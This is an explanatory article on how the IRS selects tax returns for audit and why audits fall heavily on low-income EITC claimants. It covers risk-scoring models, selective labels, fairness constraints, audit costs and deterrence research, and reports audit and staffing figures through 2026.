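# Who gets audited: how automated tax audit selection spreads its burden, and how to hold state risk scoring to account

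## How a tax agency decides which returns to audit

A tax audit is a tax agency's check on whether a taxpayer reported the right amount of tax. In the United States, people work out their own income tax each year on a tax return and send it to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The IRS accepts most returns as filed but picks a small share for audit and asks those taxpayers to back up what they reported. For tax year 2014, it picked about 781,000 of some 148 million individual returns, or 0.53 percent.

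Tax agencies use rules and statistical models to select many of the returns they audit, and the burden falls unevenly. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers, although the agency does not record race. This disparity is hard to explain without knowing how the IRS selects returns.

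### Forms of audit

The IRS conducts most audits by mail. In a correspondence audit, it writes to the taxpayer about one or two items on the return and asks for documents, such as school records showing that a child lived at the taxpayer's address. If nothing arrives by the deadline, the IRS generally disallows the item and issues a notice of deficiency, the formal letter that sets out the extra tax. In a field or office audit, an examiner meets the taxpayer, usually about something harder to settle on paper, such as unreported business income. According to the *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*, the agency closed 441,578 audits of individuals in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 and conducted 393,767 of them, or 89 percent, by mail.

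An audit can come before or after the agency pays a refund. In a pre-refund audit, the IRS holds back the refund, or the disputed part of it, until the case closes, and a taxpayer who never answers usually doesn't get the money. In a post-refund audit, the taxpayer already has the money and the IRS must ask for it back. Either way, the taxpayer can appeal within the IRS or in federal court.

Some IRS letters feel like audits to the people who receive them, but the agency does not count them as audits. It corrects arithmetic on its own authority and compares returns with what employers and banks report about the same people. It closed 987,460 of these matching cases in fiscal 2025, about twice the number of audits. Elzayn and colleagues point out that these checks remove many returns with plain evidence of error from the audit process. Audit selection deals largely with the doubtful returns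 that remain, and the agency uses prediction to choose among them.

### The Earned Income Tax Credit

Much of that doubt concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a refundable credit for workers with low and middle incomes. If the credit is larger than the tax a person owes, the government pays out the difference in cash. About 31 million households receive it, at a cost of $64 billion a year, which makes it the largest cash-based safety net programme in the country. The amount rises with earnings, levels off and then shrinks, and it depends heavily on how many children the worker has. In 2014 the maximum was $496 for a worker without children and $6,143 for one with three or more.

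To claim a child, a taxpayer must live with the child for more than half the year, and the child must be their son or daughter, stepchild, grandchild, niece, nephew, sibling or other listed relative. The child must generally be under 19, or under 24 if a full-time student. If two adults both qualify to claim the same child, tie-breaker rules decide between them. These rules are easy to apply to a married couple with two children at home, but when parents are separated, or a child moves between a mother and a grandmother, it can be hard to know who may claim the child, let alone prove it by post.

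The government estimated in the early 2020s that about 25 percent of EITC spending was improper, meaning that it went to people who did not qualify or in the wrong amount. Many observers blame the complicated rules, while others see a reason for more enforcement. Politicians had already chosen enforcement in a 1997 deal, in which House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit's funding and the Clinton administration agreed to police it more heavily. In the years before the recent cuts, at least 40 percent of individual audits were of returns claiming the EITC, which about 19 percent of taxpayers claimed in 2014.

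Cost also favors EITC audits. IRS officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, that these audits are narrow and quick, so the agency can do more of them (*Tax Enforcement*, 2024). In 2014 the IRS handled 94 percent of its audits of EITC claimants by mail, and about two-thirds took place before it paid the refund. According to the Data Book for fiscal 2025, a mail audit of a return picked for its EITC claim led on average to about $6,100 in recommended extra tax, compared with about $79,000 for a field audit of an individual.

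Federal law requires the IRS to measure improper payments, and this requirement sets a minimum number of EITC returns it must audit at random for research. Operational audits, in which the agency picks a return because it looks suspect, are far more numerous. No such rule sets their number, and the IRS decides how many go to EITC claimants.

### Score, rank, cut

In model-based selection, a rule or statistical model gives each return a risk score that ranks it by predicted noncompliance. The agency audits the highest-scoring returns first and works down until the budget runs out. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022), which tested selection methods on IRS data, set the budget at 0.644 percent of returns (about one in 155), the average coverage from 2010 to 2014. The cutoff depends on the budget rather than on a fixed score, so the same return could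 be audited in one year but not in a year with less money.

For refundable credits, the IRS first decides how many returns to audit. A planning tool uses the results of past audits to forecast what different mixes of cases would yield, within limits such as staff hours. Staff can set it to favour any of four aims: dollars gained, a low share of audits that change nothing, speed, or the share of taxpayers who write back. In recent years they have chosen dollars. Officials also told GAO that changing the weights tends to produce similar plans, which suggests that the agency could add another aim, such as fairness between groups, without giving up much revenue.

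For decades the scores themselves came from fairly simple statistics. The IRS has used classification models since the 1970s, and although it keeps the details secret, Black and colleagues describe the historical approach as a form of linear discriminant analysis, a method for telling two groups apart. It starts from past audits, sorted into returns with significant errors and returns without. For each entry on the return it compares the averages of the two groups, and the entry earns a large weight if those averages lie far apart relative to the ordinary variation between returns. In symbols, with x standing for the entries on one return:

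score = w · x, where w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ holds the average entries on returns with errors, and μ₀ holds the averages on returns without them. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how closely entries move together. Dividing by it keeps the method from counting one signal twice when, say, mortgage interest and property tax rise together. The score is a weighted sum, so an analyst can see which entries raised it. But the weights are fixed, so an extra $1,000 of deductions adds the same amount to the score at an income of $20,000 as at $2 million, unless someone has manually added a comparison with income.

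EITC returns mostly go through a different system, the Dependent Database, which selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns audited for 2014. It began in 2001 as a set of hand-written rules. Some rules use only tax return data, such as filing status, types of income or a dependant who appears on two returns. Others check the children claimed against outside records. The Federal Case Registry, from the Department of Health and Human Services, holds child support orders and custody status, and may cover a child whose parents have divorced or who receives public assistance. Kidlink, from the Social Security Administration, links newborns' Social Security numbers to those of their parents, generally for births after 1998. The system flags a return if these records contradict it and is less likely to do so if they agree.

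Neither Kidlink nor the custody registry shows where a child lived for most of a given year, which the legal test depends on. Kidlink also covers only parents, so it cannot confirm the claim of a grandmother who is entitled to the credit for a grandson she is raising. A 2011 IRS assessment found the custody registry too unreliable to justify denying claims automatically. The agency still uses it to choose pre-refund audits because it considers the registry a strong sign of risk. This is somewhat reasonable, since an audit gives taxpayers a chance to prove their claims, but the IRS holds the money while they look for proof.

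A flagged return then goes to a scoring model. The model used from 2009 until 2024 had 44 rules, derived by data mining old audits, for predicting that an audit would change the return. Each rule had a confidence value, and the score combined the sum of the confidence values with the number of rules triggered. GAO noticed that a return could score lower than another even if it triggered all the same rules and more. The same can happen with an average. A return that triggers one rule worth 0.9 averages 0.9, but one that also triggers a rule worth 0.5 averages 0.7. In 2024 the IRS replaced the old model with a machine learning model, which chose largely different returns in its pilot.

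After scoring, the system selects returns from the highest score down until it has filled the planned workload, and no examiner reviews the choice. A smaller number of refundable credit cases come from referrals by other offices or from staff who pick returns by hand. In some other IRS programmes, a model ranks returns by total noncompliance, and examiners then read them and decide which issues are worth pursuing.

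### What the audits leave unseen

It is hard to tell whether these selection methods work, because the agency learns whether a return is accurate only by auditing it. If it had ten returns and could audit three, for example, it would not learn whether the other seven were accurate.

| Return | Risk score | True underreporting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | $600 |
| B | 0.88 | $0 |
| C | 0.81 | $900 |
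| D | 0.74 | $5,000 |
| E | 0.63 | $0 |
| F | 0.55 | $300 |
| G | 0.40 | $0 |
| H | 0.31 | $8,000 |
| I | 0.22 | $0 |
| J | 0.10 | $0 |

Underreporting here means the amount by which a return understates the tax owed, whether through missing income, excess deductions or wrongly claimed credits. The agency audits A, B and C and finds errors on two of them. Half of all the returns contain errors and the average shortfall is $1,480, but estimates based on these three audits would be two-thirds and $500. Because the audits overestimate the error rate and underestimate the shortfall, no single correction would fix both. The agency also has no way of finding out that H exists.

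Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The outcome, or label, is known only for the selected cases, which differ from the rest because of how they were selected. Auditing more returns chosen the same way does not help. A more sophisticated model does not help either if it is trained only on returns like A, B and C, because it will have learned nothing about returns like H.

The remedy is to audit some returns at random. The IRS does this through its National Research Program, which samples all filers and examines each sampled return almost line by line. It did between about 13,500 and 15,500 of these audits a year from 2010 to 2014, roughly one return in 10,000, and they made up about 2 percent of audited returns for tax year 2014. The sample is stratified, meaning that the IRS divides filers into groups and samples some groups more heavily than others. Analysts correct for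 this with weights when they estimate totals. If the IRS audits one return in 100 from a small group and one in 10,000 from everyone else, each audited return counts as 100 returns in the small group and as 10,000 in the rest. Both Black and colleagues and Elzayn and colleagues built their simulations on the 71,878 audits from those five years.

Random research audits are expensive, and because they select people at random, they audit many who have done nothing wrong. Black and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the programme understates evasion at high incomes, so comparisons of rich and poor based on these data tend to make the rich look more compliant than they are.

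An analyst who knows the true tax owed for every return in a sample can evaluate a selection method. For the Dependent Database, the IRS has relied most on the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without a change to the tax owed. In the example, the rate is one in three, because the audit of B ends without a change. For tax year 2021, it was about 13 percent across all closed individual audits and 19 percent for those that began with an EITC claim. The IRS treats a low rate as a sign of fairness, since it means that fewer accurate taxpayers are audited. But a low rate can be misleading, because a default audit, which the agency closes against the taxpayer for lack of a sufficient reply, generally counts as a change.

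The no-change rate also ignores how much money each audit finds. Had the agency audited A, C and F, its no-change rate would have been zero, but it would have found only $1,800. Researchers compare such results with those of an oracle, an imaginary selector that knows the true result of every audit in advance. An oracle choosing the audits that find the most money would pick H, D and C and find $13,900. The model's own choice of A, B and C found $1,500, or 11 percent of that. No real agency could match an oracle, but the gap shows how much a method misses, and the oracle's list shows who would face audits if prediction were perfect. Only random research audits make this comparison possible, because nobody can know which unexamined returns an oracle would pick.

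### Audit rates and audit staff since 2021

A tax year's audit rate takes years to become final because the IRS normally has three years from a return's due date to assess more tax. In its latest Data Book, released in June, the IRS (2026) treats 2021 as the most recent tax year outside that window. The book's audit table counts both closed and open audits and groups them by total positive income, which is a person's income from all sources, ignoring losses.

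| Total positive income, tax year 2021 | Returns audited | Audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54,094 | 1.8% |
| $1 to $25,000 | 227,506 | 0.5% |
| $25,000 to $500,000 | 201,856 | 0.2% |
| $500,000 to $1 million | 10,645 | 0.6% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 8,174 | 0.9% |
| $5 million to $10 million | 2,771 | 3.9% |
| $10 million or more | 3,375 | 6.6% |
| All individual returns | 510,375 | 0.3% |
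| Returns claiming the EITC (also counted above) | 224,123 | 0.7% |

A person reporting under $25,000 in income was more than twice as likely to face an audit as someone reporting between $25,000 and $500,000. People with the highest incomes had the highest audit rates, but there were few of them. People reporting $1 to $25,000 accounted for 45 percent of the audits.

Twenty-one percent of the individual audits that the IRS closed in fiscal 2025 began with an EITC claim, compared with about 44 percent for tax year 2021. This fits a plan, which GAO reported in 2024, to conduct fewer mail audits of refundable credits. But people with positive incomes below $50,000 still made up 49 percent of the closed audits.

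The total number of audits is falling as well, though the count of closed audits hardly shows it yet because audits can take years to finish. The IRS closed 497,621 audits of all kinds in fiscal 2025, against the 505,514 that the IRS (2025) reported for the year before. Individual audit starts fell 30 percent from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025, and 27 percent among people with incomes above $400,000, according to a report by the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, summarised in Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. The exact size of the fall is uncertain. Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) gives rounded counts that go from about 387,000 starts to 307,000, a drop of only 21 percent, and does not explain the difference. The IRS division for small businesses and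 the self-employed told the inspector general that it had paused new audits from March 2025 to the end of that fiscal year because it did not know what resources it would have.

Staff numbers explain much of this. The IRS had 20,098 examination and collection employees at the end of fiscal 2023 and 27,217 a year later, after a hiring drive funded by the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. It had 19,612 by the end of fiscal 2025 and 17,517 on 10 January 2026. *TIGTA Flags Major IRS Management and Performance Challenges for 2026* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) reports that the agency as a whole shrank from roughly 103,000 people to 77,000 between January and May 2025. The extra enforcement money ran out at the end of December 2025. CFO Brew reports that the House Appropriations Committee has since advanced a budget that would cut almost $1.4 billion more from enforcement in fiscal 2027.

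Frank Bisignano, the agency's chief executive, defended the IRS to lawmakers in 2026 by saying that it is using technology to target its audits more efficiently (NPR, *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?*, 2026). The agency's research and analytics unit, which helped develop the 2024 scoring model, lost 63 of its AI-focused employees in early 2025, according to a GAO audit (covered in The Washington Times, 2026).

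## Checking how audits fall across income groups

An analyst with access to IRS data can test a claim that audits are targeted efficiently by comparing the audit rate at each income level with how much people at that level underreport. The underreporting figures have to come from random research audits.

Black and colleagues compared audit rates with underreported tax for tax years 2010 to 2014, after sorting returns into ten equal groups by total positive income. The share of returns that understated tax by more than $200 rose almost steadily with income, and the average error was largest in the top tenth. But after 2010 the IRS audited people in the second, third and fourth tenths, who reported roughly $6,700 to $26,000, at a higher rate than people in any tenth above them. In 2014 it audited people with the lowest incomes at a higher rate than everyone else reporting up to $1 million,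 except those close to that limit.

Budget cuts contributed to this. The audit rate for people with incomes of $1 million to $5 million fell from about 8 percent in 2010 to 2.2 percent in 2016. Between 2010 and 2019 the IRS lost 15 percent of the examiners who audit by mail and 25 to 40 percent of those who audit in person, and in-person examiners handle more of the high-income cases.

The peak in audit rates among low earners comes mostly from the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). When Black and colleagues left out audits that looked only at eligibility for the credit, the 2014 peak fell from about 1.2 percent to 0.7 percent. When they left out all claimants with less than $25,000 of self-employment income, the peak almost disappeared.

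A low reported income is not always a low income. Someone who hides $200,000 of business profit may look poor on paper, and auditing that person is no injustice to the poor. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) analysed random audits in which about 21 percent of net underreporting came from people in the lowest group by reported income. But when Black and colleagues sorted people by the income that auditors had established, the rise in errors with income became even clearer.

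The mismatch continued after the years they studied. GAO's *Tax Compliance* (2022) found that audit rates fell at every income level between tax years 2010 and 2019, and fell most for people with incomes of $200,000 or more. The Fiscal Times, reporting on the same work, said that average hours per audit more than doubled for that group and stayed about level for people with lower incomes. According to early figures for 2019 in Hansen's *Higher Taxes?* (2022), the IRS audited 0.4 percent of people with incomes under $25,000 and 0.17 percent of those with incomes between $25,000 and $500,000.

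*IRS Audits Poorest Families at Five Times the Rate for Everyone Else*, by TRAC, a data research centre at Syracuse University, compares audit rates for the lowest-income wage earners who claimed the EITC with those for all other taxpayers. In fiscal 2021 the IRS audited 13.0 of every 1,000 of these wage earners and 2.6 of every 1,000 other taxpayers. The wage earners filed 15 percent of returns and received 47 percent of the audits.

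Comparisons like these count a letter about one credit and a months-long field examination as one audit each. This can make the rich look more heavily audited than they are. According to TRAC, revenue agents, the IRS's most highly trained examiners, carried out 63 percent of the audits of people reporting more than $1 million in fiscal 2020 but only 46 percent in fiscal 2022. Analysts should therefore report mail and in-person audits separately.

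### Vertical equity

Most research on fairness in machine learning concerns horizontal equity, which means treating similar people alike. Black and colleagues studied vertical equity, which means treating people in different circumstances in suitably different ways. Tax law does this by charging higher rates on higher incomes, but it is less obvious how audit selection should vary with income.

They tested for monotonicity, the condition that the audit rate never falls as income rises. If b and b′ are two income tenths, then

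P(audit | b) ≥ P(audit | b′) whenever b ≥ b′

One argument for this rule is that errors are more common and larger at higher incomes. Another is that an audit does more harm to someone with little money to spare. Black and colleagues also compared each selection method with an oracle that picks the largest errors. This oracle would audit about 2 percent of the top tenth of people by reported income, or about 4.5 percent of the top tenth by true income.

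The test has weaknesses, some of which Black and colleagues point out. It isn't based on a full analysis of what audits cost and achieve. Equal audit rates for everyone would pass it, although the top tenth of earners owe far more of the missing tax. The oracle would fail a strict version based on reported income, because it would audit up to 1 percent of people who report little or nothing. A policymaker may also see wrongly claiming a credit as different from hiding income. An audit rate that falls as income rises is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the system is unfair.

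### Ranking by probability, dollars or return per dollar

A model could have caused the mismatch by ranking returns on the wrong quantity. Suppose an agency can audit only one of two returns.

| | Return A | Return B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 90% | 40% |
| Size of the error, if there is one | $1,500 | $20,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $25 | $400 |
| Expected dollars found | $1,350 | $8,000 |
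| Expected dollars per dollar of cost | $54 | $20 |

An agency picks A if it ranks returns by the chance of an error or by dollars found per dollar spent, and B if it ranks them by expected dollars. All three rankings use the same correct information about the two taxpayers. A return like A might come from a cashier with a doubtful claim for a child, and one like B from the owner of a building firm.

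A classification model predicts whether a return contains an error, and a regression model predicts the size of the error. Black and colleagues trained both kinds on three-quarters of the random research audits and tested them on the remaining quarter. Each model ranked the test returns, and the simulated agency audited the top 0.644 percent, equivalent to about 1.125 million audits a year nationwide.

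They used linear discriminant analysis, a weighted-sum method similar to the IRS's historical approach, and two more flexible methods built from decision trees. A decision tree sorts returns by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the return reports self-employment income. A random forest averages many trees, and gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors.

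| Ranking method | Tax found | No-change rate | Cost of examiners' time | Audits shared with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis, chance of error | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion | 9% |
| Random forest, chance of error | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion | 0% |
| Gradient boosting, chance of error | $4.05 billion | 4.2% | $0.08 billion | 0% |
| Random forest, dollars | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion | 23% |
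| Gradient boosting, dollars | $10.20 billion | 20.0% | $0.50 billion | 22% |
| Oracle | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion | 100% |

When the random forest selected returns by their predicted chance of an error, only one audit in 29 turned up nothing, but the audits found half as much money as those chosen by the older method. The random forest also moved audits to the lower-middle and middle of the income range and selected nobody in the top fifth. Gradient boosting concentrated audits on the fourth to eighth income deciles.

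Black and colleagues attribute this to errors being easier to predict on modest returns than on wealthy people's returns, which may or may not hide something large. When the agency can audit only one return in 155 and picks those most likely to contain errors, returns with near-certain small errors fill the list before any with a probable large one. Black and colleagues suggest that the same could happen wherever an agency ranks people by the probability of wrongdoing, for instance in the policing of blue-collar and white-collar crime.

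Linear discriminant analysis did better on vertical equity, with audit rates that rose roughly with income. This is probably because its score is a weighted sum of dollar amounts, which tend to be larger on richer people's returns. Logistic regression, another simple method, gave a similar result. If linear discriminant analysis, the kind of model the IRS has traditionally used, leads to more audits of high earners, the heavy auditing of low earners in 2014 probably had another source, such as the separate system for EITC returns.

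Predicting dollars instead of the probability of an error moved audits to the top income tenths and more than tripled the money the random forest found. It also raised the no-change rate to 23.3 percent. Across 1.125 million audits, that is about 262,000 people examined over returns with little or nothing wrong, compared with about 39,000 under the model that predicted errors. Black and colleagues consider this a good trade because it raises revenue and reduces audits of low earners. Someone who thinks an audit system's first duty is to leave honest people alone could reasonably disagree, although the additional honest people audited would mostly be well off.

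An agency might keep its classification model and raise the threshold for what counts as an error. Black and colleagues tried this with the random forest. At $1,000 the audits fell in much the same places, and at $5,000 they moved even further towards low incomes. They shifted to the top incomes only at $10,000. The audits selected at that threshold found $10.1 billion, about as much as the regression model's, but 64 percent of them led to no change. Some of that 64 percent may have found errors smaller than $10,000, so the comparison with the regression model is rough.

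### Fairness constraints on income groups

Computer scientists have developed methods that force a model to treat groups equally, and Black and colleagues applied them with income tenths as the groups. Demographic parity requires the same audit rate in every tenth. Equal true positive rates require that people whose returns contain errors face the same chance of an audit whatever their income. Equalized odds also requires an equal chance of audit across incomes for people whose returns are accurate.

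Equalized odds ought to produce audit rates that rise with income, because errors do. Take two groups of n returns each, with m₁ errors in the poorer group and m₂ in the richer. If the agency audits a share β of the returns with errors and a share α of the accurate ones, a group with m errors receives βm + α(n − m) audits. The difference between the groups is then

A₂ − A₁ = (β − α)(m₂ − m₁)

Suppose that each group has 1,000 returns, and that 300 contain errors in the poorer group and 500 in the richer. If the agency audits 1 percent of the returns with errors (β) and 0.2 percent of the accurate ones (α), the poorer group receives 4.4 audits on average and the richer group 6. With these error rates, the richer group gets more audits as long as β is larger than α.

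In practice the constraints did badly.

| Random forest predicting the chance of an error | Tax found | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
| Equal audit rates | $2.75 billion | 8.0% |
| Equal true positive rates | $0.69 billion | 12.4% |
| Equalized odds | $0.53 billion | 13.6% |
| Audit rate must not fall with income | $3.00 billion | 4.0% |

Imposing equalized odds cut revenue by more than four-fifths, with audits finding an average of about $470 each. It reduced the concentration of audits on people with low and middle incomes, but the richest people were still audited far less than they would be under the oracle.

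The constraints failed because they applied to the wrong decision. The training method equalises a model's yes-or-no predictions across the whole population. This worked: when trained for equal rates, the model predicted an error for 35 to 37 percent of returns in every income tenth. But the agency audits well under 1 percent of returns, and the method doesn't guarantee equal rates among the highest-ranked ones. Among those, the model selected almost none from the four highest tenths, where incomes start at about $47,000. Black and colleagues also tried adjusting the cutoffs for each group after training. For equal audit rates and equal true positive rates, this left the pattern of audits unchanged, because new cutoffs mainly affect borderline predictions and the audits go to the most confident ones.

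Requiring that audit rates not fall as income rises cost much less, at $50 million, because this rule applied only to the choice of returns to audit. The unconstrained model estimated each return's probability of error. A linear program, a standard method for finding the best choice within fixed limits, then picked the returns most likely to contain errors while giving each income tenth at least as many audits as the one below. The no-change rate rose by only half a percentage point, so the model could evidently find near-certain errors in every tenth.

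The program also satisfied the rule easily, by giving every income tenth from the fourth upwards the same audit rate, the lowest that the rule allowed for the top tenths. Only 1 percent of the audits it selected were also on the oracle's list. The regression model, which had no constraint, found more than three times as much money, and its audit rate rose with income almost throughout. An agency that can change the prediction target should try that before adding a fairness rule to a model with the wrong target.

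### The cost of audits

Every simulation so far fixed the number of audits, but an agency has a budget in dollars. Black and colleagues estimated the cost of each audit from the examiner's hours and pay, averaged by income tenth and type of return. Some audits in the top tenth cost 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. The researchers then gave the simulated agency a budget of $125 million, the estimated yearly average for 2010 to 2014, and had it start with the returns expected to yield the most money per dollar spent on auditing. This order finds the most money for a fixed budget.

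Nearly all the audits went to low earners, whichever model made the predictions. In the invented example, one audit of B costs $400 and would find $8,000 on average. The same $400 pays for 16 audits like A, which together would find $21,600 on average. The simulated pattern resembled the IRS's actual audits in 2014. Black and colleagues suggest that pressure to make a shrinking budget go further may help explain the agency's choices.

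Auditing returns in order of expected dollars until the budget ran out did not help either. With $125 million, audits selected by the random forest that predicted dollars found $2.2 billion, less than the $3.7 billion found using the forest that predicted errors, because expensive audits used up the budget quickly. Black and colleagues conclude that fairer and more productive selection needs a larger budget.

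The size of the cost effect is doubtful because the simulation combines the costs of ordinary audits, many of them brief exchanges of letters, with the money found by research audits that cover almost the whole return. It therefore credits cheap mail audits with finding errors they would probably miss. This may be why the best simulated selection finds $21.1 billion for $125 million, or $169 for every dollar spent, which is far more than the IRS achieves.

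The cost estimate also leaves out overhead. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, added managers' pay, benefits, training, buildings, computers and central administration from the IRS's internal accounts. An average mail audit of a 2010 to 2014 return took 1.4 hours of an examiner's time, or $31 in pay, but cost $564 with overhead. An average in-person audit took 28.7 hours, or $1,097 in pay, and cost $6,418 with overhead. The in-person audit was therefore 35 times as expensive as the mail audit in examiners' pay alone, but 11 times as expensive with overhead included.

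This can change which return the agency should audit. If the $25 and $400 in the example cover only examiners' pay, and overhead grows in the proportions that Boning and colleagues found, a mail audit of A costs about $455 and an in-person audit of B about $2,340. Auditing A then brings in about $3.00 per dollar spent and auditing B about $3.40, so B is the better choice. If extra audits add nothing to central administration costs, the two audits bring in almost the same amount, about $5 per dollar. The efficiency case for auditing low earners therefore depends heavily on how the agency allocates its overhead.

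Mail and in-person audits brought in about the same revenue per dollar of full cost on average. Mail audits brought in $1,204 each, or $2.13 per dollar, and in-person audits $13,930, or $2.17. The return on mail audits would be higher if the revenue figure leaves out refunds that the IRS held back and never paid.

GAO used a narrower measure, recommended tax per audit hour, and found that audits of the lowest-income taxpayers, particularly EITC claimants, produced more than audits of any group except the highest-income one. IRS officials said this was partly because mail audits take little time. The hourly figure leaves out overhead, and recommended tax can differ from the tax actually collected. Black and colleagues add that these audits cost little partly because the IRS chose to conduct them by mail and to treat a failure to reply as an admission. They cite a study in which up to 75 percent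 of EITC mail audits went against the taxpayer because the letter was undeliverable or the reply was missing or insufficient.

### Evasion that random audits miss

Black and colleagues did not have the IRS's models or its full selection procedure, so their results show what certain kinds of model do with IRS data but cannot establish why the agency audited any particular group. The results remain relevant because the IRS has moved towards the methods the researchers tested. According to *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025), a survey of AI in the Treasury, the agency uses machine learning to pick returns for audit, including those of high-income individuals, large partnerships and hedge funds.

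Random research audits can miss some of the income that rich people fail to report. Guyton and colleagues examined 105,167 of these audits from tax years 2006 to 2013. The audits found that people underreported about 4 to 5 percent of their true income across most of the distribution, but less than 1 percent among the richest one in 10,000. That lower rate may partly reflect income the audits missed.

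To test this, Guyton and colleagues studied people who had disclosed hidden foreign assets during special enforcement programmes from 2009 to 2012. The richest people were heavily over-represented among them, and the random audits had rarely detected foreign accounts even when they existed.

They also looked at partnerships and S corporations, private businesses whose profits appear on their owners' personal returns. Examiners who audited an owner usually did not check whether the business had reported its income correctly. Separate random audits of S corporations found that the companies underreported about 20 percent of their net income, five times as much as the research audits of individuals had detected in all such businesses.

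Guyton and colleagues then estimated how much the audits had missed, under three sets of assumptions. Without a correction, the top 1 percent of earners accounted for 11.4 percent of all unreported income. The corrections raise that share by 9 to 33 percentage points, to between about 20 and 44 percent. The range is wide because data on hidden evasion are scarce. The figures predate 2014, when foreign banks began to report Americans' accounts, so offshore evasion may now be a smaller share of the total.

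The oracle in the simulations is therefore imperfect, because it relies on what auditors found. The true mismatch between audits and underreporting is probably larger than Black and colleagues measured. A model trained on these audits, even one that predicts dollar amounts, would also treat skilled evaders as honest taxpayers, because the training data record them that way.

Auditing more rich people in the usual way would not necessarily recover the missing money, because ordinary audits would miss much of the same evasion. Finding it takes specialist staff and outside information. Guyton and colleagues also point out that hiding income well has a fixed cost, such as lawyers and shell companies, that is worth paying only if you have a lot to hide. A higher audit rate at the top makes that expense more worthwhile. The IRS would therefore have to improve its audits of rich people as well as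 do more of them.

### Revenue and deterrence by income

The simulations count only the money an audit finds on one year's return. Audits may also change what people report afterwards, and this could alter which audits are worth doing.

Boning and colleagues studied about 710,000 in-person audits of returns for 2010 to 2014. Audits of richer people took longer and cost more, but the revenue from audits rose with income much faster than the cost did.

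| Income group | Cost per audit | Revenue per audit | Revenue per dollar, average audit | Revenue per dollar, extra audit | Extra audit, including deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $5,218 | $4,984 | $0.96 | $1.31 | about $5 |
| 70th to 80th percentile | $5,221 | $8,270 | $1.58 | $2.17 | $9.06 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | $6,863 | $14,973 | $2.18 | $2.99 | $12.48 |
| Top 0.1 percent | $15,170 | $95,491 | $6.29 | $8.63 | about $36, if deterrence is the same |

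Boning and colleagues used the IRS's cuts to check whether extra audits bring in less than average ones, as they would if the agency did its best audits first. The overall audit rate fell 40 percent between tax years 2010 and 2014, but revenue per dollar of examiners' pay barely moved, from $11.00 to $11.20. The agency had evidently not cut its least productive audits first, so restoring the lost ones should bring in about as much as the average audit. Extra audits have a higher return than average ones in the table because about 27 percent of costs, mainly central administration, would not grow.

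To measure deterrence, Boning and colleagues matched people whom the IRS had randomly selected for research audits with unaudited people of similar income and type of return, and followed both groups for up to 14 years. The audited people later paid about $300 more tax a year. Over 14 years, after discounting later payments, this came to $3,258, or 3.2 times the $1,026 that the audit itself raised. Boning and colleagues report that Danish and British studies also found yearly effects of 20 to 35 percent of the money first recovered, although the Danish study covered only one year after the audit and the British one up to eight.

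The estimates for the richest people are weak because few of them receive random audits and their incomes swing widely. After limiting the influence of extreme values, Boning and colleagues got a deterrence effect of 4 to 5 times the initial revenue for the top 1 percent, but the margins of error include zero. Without that limit, the estimates turn sharply negative. Boning and colleagues therefore leave the top 1 percent out of their main result, and the $36 in the table is an extrapolation. An earlier American study had found that audits lowered later tax payments in the top fifth. Boning and colleagues attribute this to comparing people from different audit years, and they find a positive effect after correcting for it. Their 2025 published version keeps the main result of more than $12 per extra dollar for taxpayers above the 90th percentile and $5 for those below the median.

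Even the $5 for the bottom half should be read with care, because it comes from in-person audits and the IRS audits most low earners by mail. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds using about 380,000 self-employed people from tax year 2014. More than 3,000 of them had an in-person audit and almost 14,000 had a mail audit. The researchers reweighted the unaudited people to match the audited ones on more than 200 variables, including the IRS's risk score.

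In-person audits raised the tax people later reported by 42 percent over two years if the audit began before they filed their next return, and by about 21 percent if it began afterwards. Late mail audits raised it by 26 percent in the following year. But early mail audits, about half of all mail audits, lowered it by 3 percent in the first year and 6 percent in the second.

Beer and colleagues could not explain the drop, and differences in the issues the audits covered did not account for it. Some people may think a second audit is unlikely so soon after the first. Others may not realise they were audited. In a survey Beer and colleagues cite, most people who had received a mail audit said they had never been audited. The sample covers only the self-employed, so a wage earner whose EITC claim the IRS questions might react differently. Still, the evidence does not support adding a deterrence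 bonus of 3.2 times to the typical audit of a low earner, which is an early letter.

Boning and colleagues also asked how much harm an audit does for each dollar it raises. If R is the extra tax that people pay per dollar of audit spending, including later years, B is the burden on them and C is the dollar spent, then

harm per dollar raised = (R + B) / (R − C)

B is set at $0.50 for every group. For people between the 20th and 30th percentiles, R is $4.78, so the harm per dollar raised is (4.78 + 0.50) / (4.78 − 1), or about $1.40. For the 90th to 99th percentiles, R is $12.48 and the harm is $1.13. Moving audits towards the higher-income group would therefore be better unless society cares at least 1.23 times as much about a dollar lost by the richer person as about one lost by the poorer person, a view few people hold. Raising tax rates on high earners usually does more harm per dollar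 than auditing them, about $1.50 to $2, because people respond by earning or reporting less.

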